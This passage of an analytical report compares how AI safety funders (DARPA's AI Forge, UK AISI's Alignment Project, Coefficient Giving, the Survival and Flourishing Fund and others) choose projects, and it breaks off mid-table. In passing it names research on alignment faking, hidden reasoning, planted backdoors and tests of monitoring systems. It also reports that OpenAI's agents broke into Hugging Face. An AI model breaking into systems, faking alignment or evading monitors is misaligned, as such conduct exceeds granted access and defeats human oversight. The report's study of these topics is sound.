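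DARPA does not mention university researchers among the participants, although only universities and military academies can lead projects. The companies and agencies were well placed to judge which problems matter to people who build and use AI, but academics had less opportunity to say which of those problems they could make progress on in a year. In June, after the list was finished, DARPA asked each university to rank the programme's three areas by interest.

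DARPA justifies public funding on the grounds that companies neglect the work. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, wrote in a slide from *Frontier AI for National Security* that "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge, 2026).

This is convincing for some of the challenges but less so for others. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can work across several levels of classified information without mixing them up, or evidence that would satisfy a military certification official. But any company that sells AI agents needs to keep them within their permissions, as the break-ins of 2026 made obvious, and any company that trains models on web data has reason to worry that someone has tampered with the data.

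DARPA also hopes that the companies will invest in these subjects themselves once university teams have shown that progress is possible. It tells companies on its programme page that AI Forge will let them use the country's best university talent for problems they don't yet compete on. So a company could help choose a topic and then receive research it would otherwise have paid for. DARPA doesn't give figures for what the eight companies already spend on each challenge, and an outsider would need them to judge how much of the research wouldn't have happened without the programme.

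### Fifteen challenges, then nine

The first list had 15 challenges in three areas. DARPA planned to revise it every six months, and by October 2026 there was a second list, with nine challenges in four areas. The second list appears in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform.

| Area | First list | Second list |
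|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of a model's behaviour; failures after many steps; automated explanations; explaining AI agents; evaluating AI for scientific discovery | Predicting failures; establishing their causes |
| Control | Steerability; provenance; containing agents; intervening during operation; evaluations that predict performance | Enforcing authorised bounds; steerability as objectives and conditions change; autonomous research and development |
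| Adversarial robustness | Tampered training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; credible benchmarks | Adaptive attackers; staying secure and available through compromise and disruption |
| Assurance | Not a separate area | Verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise; maintaining assurance over time |

Of the new items, control of autonomous research and development looks most like longer-term safety research. In this kind of research, AI systems plan and run the work largely by themselves. If they work on AI, they could produce more capable systems faster than people can check them.

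But longer-term concerns were in the programme from the start. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual definition of alignment. The first challenge under that heading covers two standard alignment problems: training objectives that fail to capture what people wanted, and models that behave well in training but fail badly in new situations. DARPA also intended the control area to prepare for human control over "future, more capable AI systems". The original challenge on containing agents included an AI scientist that goes rogue, so even autonomous research is not an entirely new topic for the programme.

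AI systems that do research now have their own heading. In the first cycle, a team interested in them had to fit its idea under containment or evaluation. The change matters because each application must address exactly one challenge, and a proposal that fits its challenge awkwardly is easy to reject.

The second list is therefore a small move towards longer-term concerns. Two of its nine headings refer to AI that does research by itself or exceeds human experts, whereas only one of the original 15 concerned AI for science at all. Several of the others sound more operational than the original headings, with more about recovering from disruption and keeping a system fit for a particular mission. Autonomous research is also no longer a distant prospect. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales, it involves very capable systems but may arrive soon, so DARPA could have added it to meet a need it expects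 within a year or two. The headings also don't show how much money each subject will get.

### From a five-page abstract to a demonstration

GovSignals describes the selection process. Riverside Research, the programme's administrator, posts the call to member universities. A university replies with an abstract of up to five pages, which Riverside Research forwards to a Governing Council. The Council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Each project runs for 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the Council. According to Marge, DARPA leads the Council, NSF co-leads it, and the AI companies form a scientific advisory board.

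Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle. If it sends more, only the first one that meets the rules goes to review. A university with ten interested laboratories must therefore reject nine of them, by whatever criteria it likes, before DARPA sees their ideas. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. If all 129 participating institutions applied in one cycle and six won, the success rate would be just under 5 per cent for each university and less than half a per cent for one of ten equally good laboratories at the same university.

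The awards are large for one-year academic grants. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information it sent to universities in June, gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher". In the first cycle, however, a project's total budget could not exceed $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Applicants estimated computing costs separately, with no fixed limit.

One-year projects suit university groups that already have their staff and methods, because recruiting a postdoctoral researcher can take several months. They suit theoretical work much less well, since it may have only a clearer idea of the problem to show after 12 months. DARPA calls the research "foundational" and the projects "fast-paced", but applicants may find it hard to meet both descriptions.

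The opportunity notice for applicants contains the formal scoring criteria, but the June request is still a good indication of what DARPA values. In it, DARPA asked universities about their research record, their partnerships with defence companies, and whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection. It also asked for evidence of "successful technology transitions", such as inventions that a company had licensed or a military programme had adopted. DARPA used the answers to build a list of interested universities, not to score proposals, so a weak answer did not necessarily count against a university later.

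The programme's basic hypothesis is that shared research on interpretability, control and robustness will lead industry and federal agencies to adopt AI faster. Winners should normally release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which makes adoption easier for the companies on the advisory board, but also for academics and foreign laboratories outside the programme.

Eligibility rules exclude some applicants before anyone assesses their science. A project's leader must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20 per cent of their time on the project. Researchers on temporary work visas can contribute but not lead, and all foreign participants need approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories cannot take part. These rules make sense for a programme with military customers, but they may also prevent the best-qualified person at a university from applying.

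### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project was open to researchers worldwide, including those at start-ups and non-profits. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the scope to two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they attempt to, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Privacy research is eligible only if it is linked to AI safety and security.

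UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, which about one in eight applications passed, compared with about three in five at the second. Reviewers had little information at the first stage. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows 500 words for the problem and proposed solution, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. The published timetable left about a week between the deadline and the shortlist.

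Reviewers at this stage applied five tests, which UK AISI's *How to apply* explains in detail:

- relevance to the project's aims;
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget;
- innovation beyond incremental improvements to existing work;
- actionability, meaning clear outputs and a plan for getting people to use them;
- the capacity of the team to deliver.

A proposal must pass all five tests, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). If reviewers scored each test out of five with a pass mark of three, an abstract proposal with four fives and a two for actionability would fail despite averaging 4.4, while a proposal with threes throughout would pass. The institute has not published scores, so its reviewers may have been more flexible, but any rule of this kind favours proposals without an obvious weakness. Work on systems that don't yet exist often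 has one, because applicants can't easily show who would use the results.

When asked how they would balance immediate impact against longer-term effects, the organisers said they would consider both, with "no inclination" towards either. The call's scope had already excluded most ordinary reliability research, so they had less need to choose between the two. For example, a proposal to stop a chatbot from misquoting train times would have failed on relevance, however quickly the team could deliver it.

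Project length probably does more to favour near-term work. The institute recommended six to 24 months for the programme in general, but four to six months for projects it paid for directly, which is even shorter than AI Forge's one-year period.

The funded projects show that reviewers interpreted actionability broadly. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris won a grant to study how rules, incentives and an AI system's memory affect its behaviour. They will produce a theoretical framework that policymakers and developers might use to design rules for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method with more predictable results, which they hope will let developers steer training towards safer models.

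In the second stage, each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor" from the institute. Sponsors could not sit on the final assessment panel, because the institute wanted to avoid "advocacy bias". In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, by contrast, Open Philanthropy thought that ten proposals had probably advanced because one reviewer argued for them. The British rule prevents an enthusiast from getting a weak proposal funded, but it also prevents an expert from saving a strong one that the panel has misunderstood.

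Sixty projects sharing £27 million would get an average of £450,000 each, and most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, AI Forge's first-cycle limit is worth about £1.1 million. The British programme spreads its money over more teams and ideas. This is sensible when nobody knows which idea will work, though a project that needs a large engineering team would struggle on £450,000.

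### A company's money without a vote

The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million before the institute announced its first grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the increase, about a fifth of the £27 million total. Microsoft also joined, while Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the project since its launch. OpenAI puts its contribution at $7.5 million and says it wants to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies. It told Business Today (2026) that the money would not "influence the existing process" of selection.

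The timing supports this. The institute had written the scope and criteria, and the September 2025 application deadline had passed, before OpenAI's involvement became public in February 2026. But the project's rules allow each funder to assess full applications by its own criteria. OpenAI apparently chose not to, but a future corporate donor might.

If the average grant had been the same size, the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 projects. The extra money therefore probably paid for a good deal of research that the programme could not otherwise have funded. Its effect on total alignment spending is less clear, because OpenAI could have spent the same $7.5 million on its own safety staff. If it would otherwise have done so, the grant moved work to independent researchers without adding to the total. That may still be worthwhile, because outsiders are freer to test assumptions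 that a company has built into its products.

The companies in AI Forge seem to have more influence than OpenAI has over the Alignment Project. OpenAI's grant came with a public promise not to interfere, but DARPA wanted the companies' views on what to study. The companies don't choose the winners, but they helped write the questions, and a university can't win with a good answer to a question that isn't on the list. Consulting them makes sense because they know more than anyone else about the most advanced systems, but they have little reason to nominate research that might embarrass them or slow their products down.

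Academic advisers can also have an interest in which projects are funded. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the British technology department (DSIT), lists Yoshua Bengio on the project's expert advisory board. One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and it gave the final decisions to a separate selection board. The field is so small that a programme that excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant would lose many of its best advisers.

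### The second round

In February 2026, DSIT promised a second funding round that summer, but it did not open. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Lack of money seems an unlikely obstacle, because the Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in October. A shortage of staff time might be one, because the first round required weeks of expert help for each of 101 teams, and the same experts are in demand for testing new models.

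The delay matters most to the 41 shortlisted teams that were not selected. If their proposals were good, a second round could have funded them with little extra reviewing. Researchers who were planning to enter the field might also have taken other jobs by now. DARPA plans more regular calls for AI Forge, with a new one about every six months. The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, so it is too early to tell whether DARPA will keep to that schedule.

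### Excluding capability gains, and betting on one approach

Before AI Forge, NSF had selected safety research differently. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme funded jointly with Open Philanthropy, for research on the safety of systems that contain machine learning. Reviewers used NSF's two usual criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, but NSF also excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary task.

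Under NSF's rule, making a program for reading medical scans more accurate would not count as safety research, even though it would reduce dangerous mistakes, but a method for recognising scans that the program can't read would count. The rule keeps grants away from work that companies would do anyway, and it limits how much safety research also makes AI more capable.

The Alignment Project's five tests include no such exclusion. Silverstein and Ganguli's project will examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, and whether it makes training more predictable. NSF's reviewers could have accepted the second aim, but the first would not have helped the proposal and might have worried them. A strict exclusion also has a drawback. If safer methods also perform better, companies will adopt them willingly, and a funder that avoids every gain in performance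 will end up with safety methods that nobody wants to use.

ARIA, the British agency for ambitious research, chose an approach first and then looked for people to carry it out. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and invited teams to build different parts of the plan. Even an excellent proposal for a different approach to safety would not have qualified. Because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly, ARIA later dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools, and concentrated on the tools themselves. Funding a single approach can waste a lot of money if the approach is wrong, but it can also produce parts that fit together, which unrelated grants are unlikely to do.

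### Comparing the criteria

The table shows how three of the programmes handle five common criteria.

| Criterion | AI Forge | Alignment Project | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additionality | Applied to topics: DARPA chose problems that it thinks industry neglects | Applicants explain why they need the money | Excludes safety gains that come mainly from better ordinary performance |
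| Time to result | 12 months, with a demonstration | 4–6 months if the institute pays directly, otherwise 6–24 | Multi-year academic grants |
| Mission relevance | One listed national security challenge | Reducing risks from misaligned AI | Safety of systems that contain machine learning |
| Adoption | Central: open licences, company advisers, interest in past transitions | Required, as "actionability" | Part of broader impacts |
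| Scientific merit | Technical review and a pitch | Feasibility, innovation and the team's record | Intellectual merit |

Of their selection criteria, funders assess additionality, or whether the work depends on their funding, least well. DARPA considers it only when choosing topics, and a company could start work on one of them soon afterwards. The Alignment Project asks applicants to justify their need for funding in a budget statement of at most 200 words, but few will say they could manage without it. UK AISI's *Grants* sets a clearer rule for the institute's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". But reviewers can hardly check this from an application. They would learn more by asking what the team will do if it is rejected, or by following up rejected applicants a year later to see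 how many did the work anyway.

Adoption matters to all these funders, and the British and American governments both use it to justify their programmes. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the Alignment Project by calling lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to the use of AI. DARPA hopes that AI Forge will lead agencies to adopt AI faster. This argument is politically useful because it makes safety research look like support for the industry, but it works best for research that reassures people. A project that found a type of AI system to be impossible to control would be extremely valuable, but it would slow adoption.

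None of the three programmes assesses whether an extra million would do more for reliability or for longer-term safety. Their criteria only help reviewers identify good proposals within a subject.

### One proposal in two calls

The hypothetical team from earlier wants to use a language model's internal activity to detect whether the model is lying. The team works at an American university and asks for £400,000 (about $540,000) over 18 months. Its members want to know whether a method that works on today's models would still work on a stronger one that was trying to hide its aims.

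The Alignment Project would be a natural place to apply. The subject is clearly relevant, the cost is in the normal range, and the team could promise a paper and a working detector. The team's hardest task would be to persuade reviewers, in 500 words, that experiments on current models can reveal anything about a model that doesn't exist yet. The work would take 18 months, which is longer than the institute's own recommended period, so another member of the coalition might have to fund it.

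The same proposal would probably fail in AI Forge. It fits the first interpretability challenge, but it would take six months too long and has no obvious military user. Its budget is also below the smallest award DARPA had in mind. The university might prefer to submit a proposal from a laboratory with better defence connections. If the team's leader is a German citizen on a temporary visa, someone else will have to lead the project.

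The team could rewrite the proposal as a 12-month, $1.2 million project. They would promise a tool that warns an intelligence analyst when a model's stated reasons don't match the real causes of its answer, and would end the project by demonstrating it on realistic reports. DARPA would then have good reason to be interested, but the British reviewers might not, because the application would no longer explain how the tool relates to misaligned AI, although adding a paragraph could fix that.

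In both versions, the team would study the same kind of model, look for the same signals and face the same uncertainty about stronger systems. The Alignment Project allows funding from other sources as long as applicants declare it, so the team might win both grants. A count based on titles would then show one award for military reliability and another for longer-term safety, even though the same people would be doing much the same experiments.

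## How foundations and AI companies select projects

A private foundation can choose what to fund more freely than a government agency can. It can announce its favourite topics, back a project because one adviser loves it, or turn down a good proposal without giving reasons.

### Stars and daggers

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical research on AI safety. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, and the funder expected to spend about $40 million on them in five months, or more if it received enough good applications. Its staff worried mainly that AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and that the techniques that could keep such agents under control might fail against much more capable ones. Almost all the research they asked for was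 therefore longer-term safety research.

Staff put a star beside eight areas they were especially eager to fund, and a dagger beside three where they would hold proposals to a high standard. They advised applicants choosing between areas to avoid those three.

| Group | Starred | Unmarked | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending models | Inputs that make a model misbehave despite its training; tests of systems that monitor and constrain AI; planted "backdoors" and other stress tests; alternatives to training on attacks | Erasing dangerous knowledge from a model | None |
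| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Models that pretend to be aligned during training; hidden meanings in models' written reasoning | Whether models have stable values; whether they can hide dangerous behaviour; whether they trick human raters | None |
| Transparency | Practical uses of interpretability | Monitoring internal activity; finding the concepts a model represents; toy models; moving reasoning into plain language; benchmarks for interpretability | New, more transparent model designs |
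| Trust from first principles | Estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Theory of why models generalise well or badly | None |
| Other approaches | None | None | Conceptual work on the risks; new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence |

On most of the starred topics, a team can experiment on an existing model and find out fairly soon whether a method works. For example, researchers can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and count how often standard alignment methods remove it. The daggered topics either have no such test or cost much more to try. A team with a new model design had to aim to use it to build a working language model at least as good as Pythia, a family of small open models.

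The marks therefore seem to favour tractable research, especially research that gives quick feedback. Such feedback is one of the main attractions of reliability work, and Coefficient's staff looked for it within longer-term safety by studying dangerous behaviour in models too weak to do much harm. But they wrote that they were far from confident that any existing technique would work on systems far beyond human level, and that the problem seemed to need fundamental research. The moonshots, the area aimed most directly at that problem, were marked with a dagger.

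One possible explanation is that reviewers would struggle to pick out the good moonshots, because anyone can describe a bold new approach in a few hundred words. Staff also admitted that the list leaned towards areas their evaluators already knew.

Inferring priorities from a list of headings is risky. The transparency group was the largest, with seven of the 21 areas, but only one of the seven had a star. That area was practical applications of interpretability, starred because interpretability methods had seldom outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals. Privacy and ethics had no areas of their own.

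Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Those invited to continue sent a fuller plan and a budget, and could expect a decision about two months later. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research organisation. Staff encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, because the call was partly an experiment to measure how much money safety researchers could use.

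The hypothetical lie-detector team's request for $540,000 over 18 months would have fitted in easily. The project would have fallen in a starred area if the team had described it as a practical use of interpretability, but in an area without a star if they had described it as monitoring a model's internal activity.

### Looking for projects instead of waiting for them

Coefficient also commissions work that nobody has proposed. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, describes what MATS fellows do with Coefficient's technical team. They process incoming proposals, which the listing calls "passive" grantmaking. In "active" grantmaking, they assess the importance, neglectedness and tractability of a project that doesn't exist yet, interview experts about it, and try to persuade someone to take it on. They also help to found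 new organisations.

Active grantmaking should have high additionality, since a team that hadn't thought of a project until a funder suggested it would probably not have done it anyway. But this approach depends on the funder's staff knowing what the field needs, and it does little for good researchers the staff have never met.

Coefficient Giving's more recent calls have covered other subjects. One on AI governance had a deadline in January 2026, and one on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February. Less than three weeks after the February deadline, Coefficient announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than it had planned, even though the call had a published budget.

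In June it opened a call worth $10–30 million on AI and human wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the money was for research, policy work and putting ideas into practice, not for building new AI health tools. There was no sign of a second technical safety call by early December 2026, though the MATS fellows' duties include drafting part of a future one.

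### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. For each round, it recruits a group of evaluators, called recommenders, and combines their opinions using the S-process, short for "simulation process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

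Applicants usually need a small advance, called a "speculation grant", before the recommenders will consider them. People trusted by Tallinn or the fund's advisers approve these grants. Each recommender then draws a curve for each application, showing how much good the first dollar would do and how the value of each further dollar falls. A program has the recommenders take turns allocating small amounts of money. Each amount goes to the application where, by that recommender's curves, it would do the most good, given what the application has already received. The recommenders discuss the results, revise their curves and run the program again. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much of his money each one directs. He can also adjust the final amounts.

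In a simple example, three recommenders distribute $600,000 in slices of $100,000, with two turns each. The table shows how much good each recommender expects from a project's first, second and third slices.

| Project | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual theory | 9, 8, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2.7, 1 |
| New benchmark | 6, 5, 4 | 8, 7, 5 | 6, 5, 4 | 6.7, 5.7, 4.3 |
| Monitoring tool | 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4 | 8, 7, 5 | 6.7, 5.7, 4.3 |

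A committee that used the averages would give $300,000 each to the benchmark and the monitoring tool. The theory would get nothing, because its first slice averages 3, lower than the 4.3 for the third slice of either other project. In the S-process, Ann spends both her turns on the theory, Ben his on the benchmark and Cara hers on the tool, so each project gets $200,000.

This isn't necessarily a better result. If Ann's numbers are right, the S-process produces 39 units of good and the committee produces 30. If Ben's or Cara's are right, the S-process produces 26 and the committee 35. The S-process is the better choice only if Ann is more than 50% likely to be right, so a funder who thinks all three are equally likely to be right should prefer the committee.

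She might well have, because a zero doesn't always reflect a considered judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender several times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that he couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, even though he worked well beyond the required hours, and that he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. If Ben and Cara gave the theory zero because they never had time to study it, and Ann did study it, her opinion should count for much more than theirs.

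Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million in recommended funding from 12 recommenders, six on a main track and three each on tracks for "freedom" and "fairness". The program also simulated an extra recommender whose curves were the average of everyone's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein had worked on correctable agents, was recommended for $1.6 million, with 97 per cent from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated average recommender. By contrast, almost three-quarters of the $919,000 recommended for the safety research group FAR.AI came from the average recommender.

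The average recommender allocated nothing to the institute, possibly because others had already met its needs, so a committee might still have funded it. A clearer case of a grant that a committee might have rejected is the $667,000 that a company called Ovelle Bio was to receive, which at least two recommenders publicly disowned.

In the S-process, a recommender's unusual opinion can still influence grants, but only as far as Tallinn trusts that person. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2–4 million each, but the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $14 million and the Fairness Track's directed $1.8 million.

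After the 2025 round, the fund used the same curves to work out what another $5 million would support, and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*. This comes unusually close to measuring marginal returns. But the recommenders compare individual applications rather than comparing reliability with longer-term safety, so the figures omit any neglected subject that attracts no applicants.

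Other donors can now use the method too. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a platform that planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, which pays them for their time but also gives them a reason to recommend whatever donors already like. Mowshowitz concedes that evaluators can game the turn-taking a little. For instance, Ben could pretend to dislike the monitoring tool because he knows Cara will fund it. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who did this would be easy to spot.

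### Funders with other aims

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, puts more emphasis on using AI with confidence. It wanted research to help people understand, predict and control the risks of the most advanced systems so that these systems can be deployed in a trustworthy way, according to the listing *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. That aim covers both reliability and longer-term safety. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, or $1–5 million or more, over one to three years. The longer grants also allow theoretical work that could not produce a demonstration within AI Forge's 12 months.

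The OpenAI Foundation is much richer, with a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 but planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. It has pledged $25 billion in total to health and "AI resilience".

The OpenAI Foundation describes AI resilience as practical technical solutions for increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. The programme covers model safety, protections for young users, and preparation for biological threats, whether natural or created with AI. Protecting teenagers from a chatbot addresses a present harm, and preparing for biological threats is a defence like those in Britain's October package. Only the model safety work could include longer-term safety research, so the resilience budget won't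 show how much the foundation spends on that research.

The foundation has given a clearer criterion in its health programme. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) justify more than $125 million in grants by arguing that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. If the foundation applied this test of additionality to AI safety, it would favour work that no company could profit from, such as studying how to correct a system that nobody yet sells.

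Some of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for people AI affects now. It has announced $250 million for workers and economies, including help for people who are already losing their jobs (The Insider, *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*). Another $50 million went to 163 American non-profits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). They work on community services, arts and local journalism, can spend the money as they choose, and don't have to use OpenAI's products. These grants put present needs first, but they help charities explore AI rather than fund research into its faults.

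The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track comes closer to funding research on present social harms. Its organisers worry that AI will concentrate wealth and power, and look for ways to "empower the disempowered". Its recommenders in 2025 included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose review questioned the division between near-term and long-term safety. Only they recommended money for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, which was to get $170,000. The hypothetical team that wants to test hiring software for age discrimination would have had a chance here, but not in Coefficient's technical call. The Fairness Track's $1.8 million was less than a twentieth of that call's budget.

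| Programme | Money | How it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical call, 2025 | About $40 million | Listed topics with stars and daggers; staff investigate |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.3 million | Recommenders take turns |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Two tiers: up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above | Technical research on the risks of advanced AI |
| OpenAI Foundation, community grants, 2026 | $50 million | Three kinds of community organisation; free choice of AI tools |

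### Would scoring rubrics help?

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group published a long criticism of five major safety funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had a personal stake, because they had turned his group down and it was closing, but he gave evidence for his criticism. Their rejection letters contained no scores and hardly mentioned any criteria, and he could find almost nobody at the five funders who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. By his count, there were three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance in the United States. He thought funders with research backgrounds were more comfortable with research.

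He wanted funders to publish a rubric that gives each criterion a fixed number of points, and to explain in writing any decision that departs from the total score. He had used such rubrics to assess services for homeless people. A housing programme could earn up to three points for getting its clients health insurance, for instance, so its managers could tell from their own records whether their funding was likely to continue.

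Grantmakers have several objections to scoring applicants with points. One is that points can distort what applicants do, since a group that earns points for meeting congressional staff may book pointless meetings. The critic answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. A harder objection to answer is that safety research has few outcomes that can be counted the way health insurance coverage can. A paper on how to correct a future AI system may look equally impressive whether or not its method would work.

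The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses numbers to record each recommender's overall judgement, but does not break it down. A rubric would make that judgement easier to check, but it could also lead funders to reject the projects that the S-process is designed to rescue. Ann's unusual theory would probably score badly for track record and practical use, even if it were brilliant. Rubrics therefore suit training programmes and other work with measurable results better than they suit speculative research.

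Funders also have practical reasons for preferring research to advocacy. Open Philanthropy told the critic that money for lobbying organisations is scarce partly because donations to them get less favourable tax treatment. Some funders do support advocacy. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2.9 million, more than 8 per cent of the round, for three groups that campaign on AI policy: the AI Policy Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

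Some funders have since changed in ways that partly address the criticism, though not necessarily because of it. EA Funds, which runs one of the five funds, has hired a full-time team for a new AI fund. Its director has 16 years' experience in non-governmental organisations, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Macroscopic Ventures, another of the five, worked with the Astralis Foundation on a call for projects, worth about $10 million, on countries other than the US and China. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes for applicants what the funders look for and what they won't support, though this is not a scoring system.

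Coefficient may have become less open. A speaker in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* complained that nobody there now blogs to explain their thinking the way its leaders used to. Applicants need reasons more than they need a points system, because a team that doesn't know why it was rejected can't tell whether to improve its proposal or drop the idea.

### Does company money steer research?

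AI companies and their owners now pay for a good deal of outside safety research. There is little direct evidence that they push it towards problems they want solved, although they might. When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it publicly promised not to influence which projects were chosen. Research that suits companies isn't proof that their money shaped it. Much of what Coefficient starred in 2025, such as finding inputs that make agents misbehave, would help any company that sells agents, but Coefficient's staff chose those topics with their own technical advisers.

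The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI may influence its choice of projects more than interference does. If bad news about OpenAI's models reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on its stake, more than the minimum it planned to give away in 2026. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. They may choose projects impartially, but outsiders have good reason to check whether the foundation ever funds research that could damage the company.

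Tallinn's record suggests that a shareholder in an AI company can fund work that might reduce the company's profits. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Shapira, a recommender in the 2026 round, says Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on training and global off switches. All of these could make Anthropic less profitable. In 2025, Tallinn's fund also recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks how AI companies handle safety, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers.

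A more likely problem is that safety funding will rise and fall with the AI companies' value. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic both list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. Stan points out that Redwood Research, one of two groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The foundation's grant made Redwood less dependent on OpenAI, but Stan argues that such scrutiny increasingly depends on how much the AI companies are worth.

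Having several funders protects an organisation less when their money depends on the same industry. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) presents the group's mix of funders as a way to stay independent and survive changes in funding. They include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a fund backed by an AI industry body. These organisations make separate decisions, so FAR.AI could lose one funder's support and keep the others'. But Schmidt's fortune comes from Google, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, holds Anthropic shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, is also heavily invested in AI. A crash in AI shares could hurt all four funders at once.

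One of the people Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less if AI stalled. This is reasonable for longer-term safety research, which could wait if more capable systems were further off. It doesn't apply to reliability work, because hospitals and banks would still be using the models they had already bought, and the companies that made those models would have less money to fix them.

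## Surveys and experiments on research priorities

Funders seldom know what another million would achieve in each area of research, so they ask researchers. The most detailed attempt is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), which asked which of 105 technical topics in reliability and security deserve money. Of the 515 researchers invited, most of whom had written papers on those topics, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants chose the categories they knew about, and each topic got about five assessments on average.

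Participants rated their agreement with two statements about each topic from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the topic's core problems and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, defined as "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact". The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra funding for the topic over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to give each topic a score out of 25.

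The table shows the top five topics and two others that help to explain the ranking.

| Rank | Topic | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
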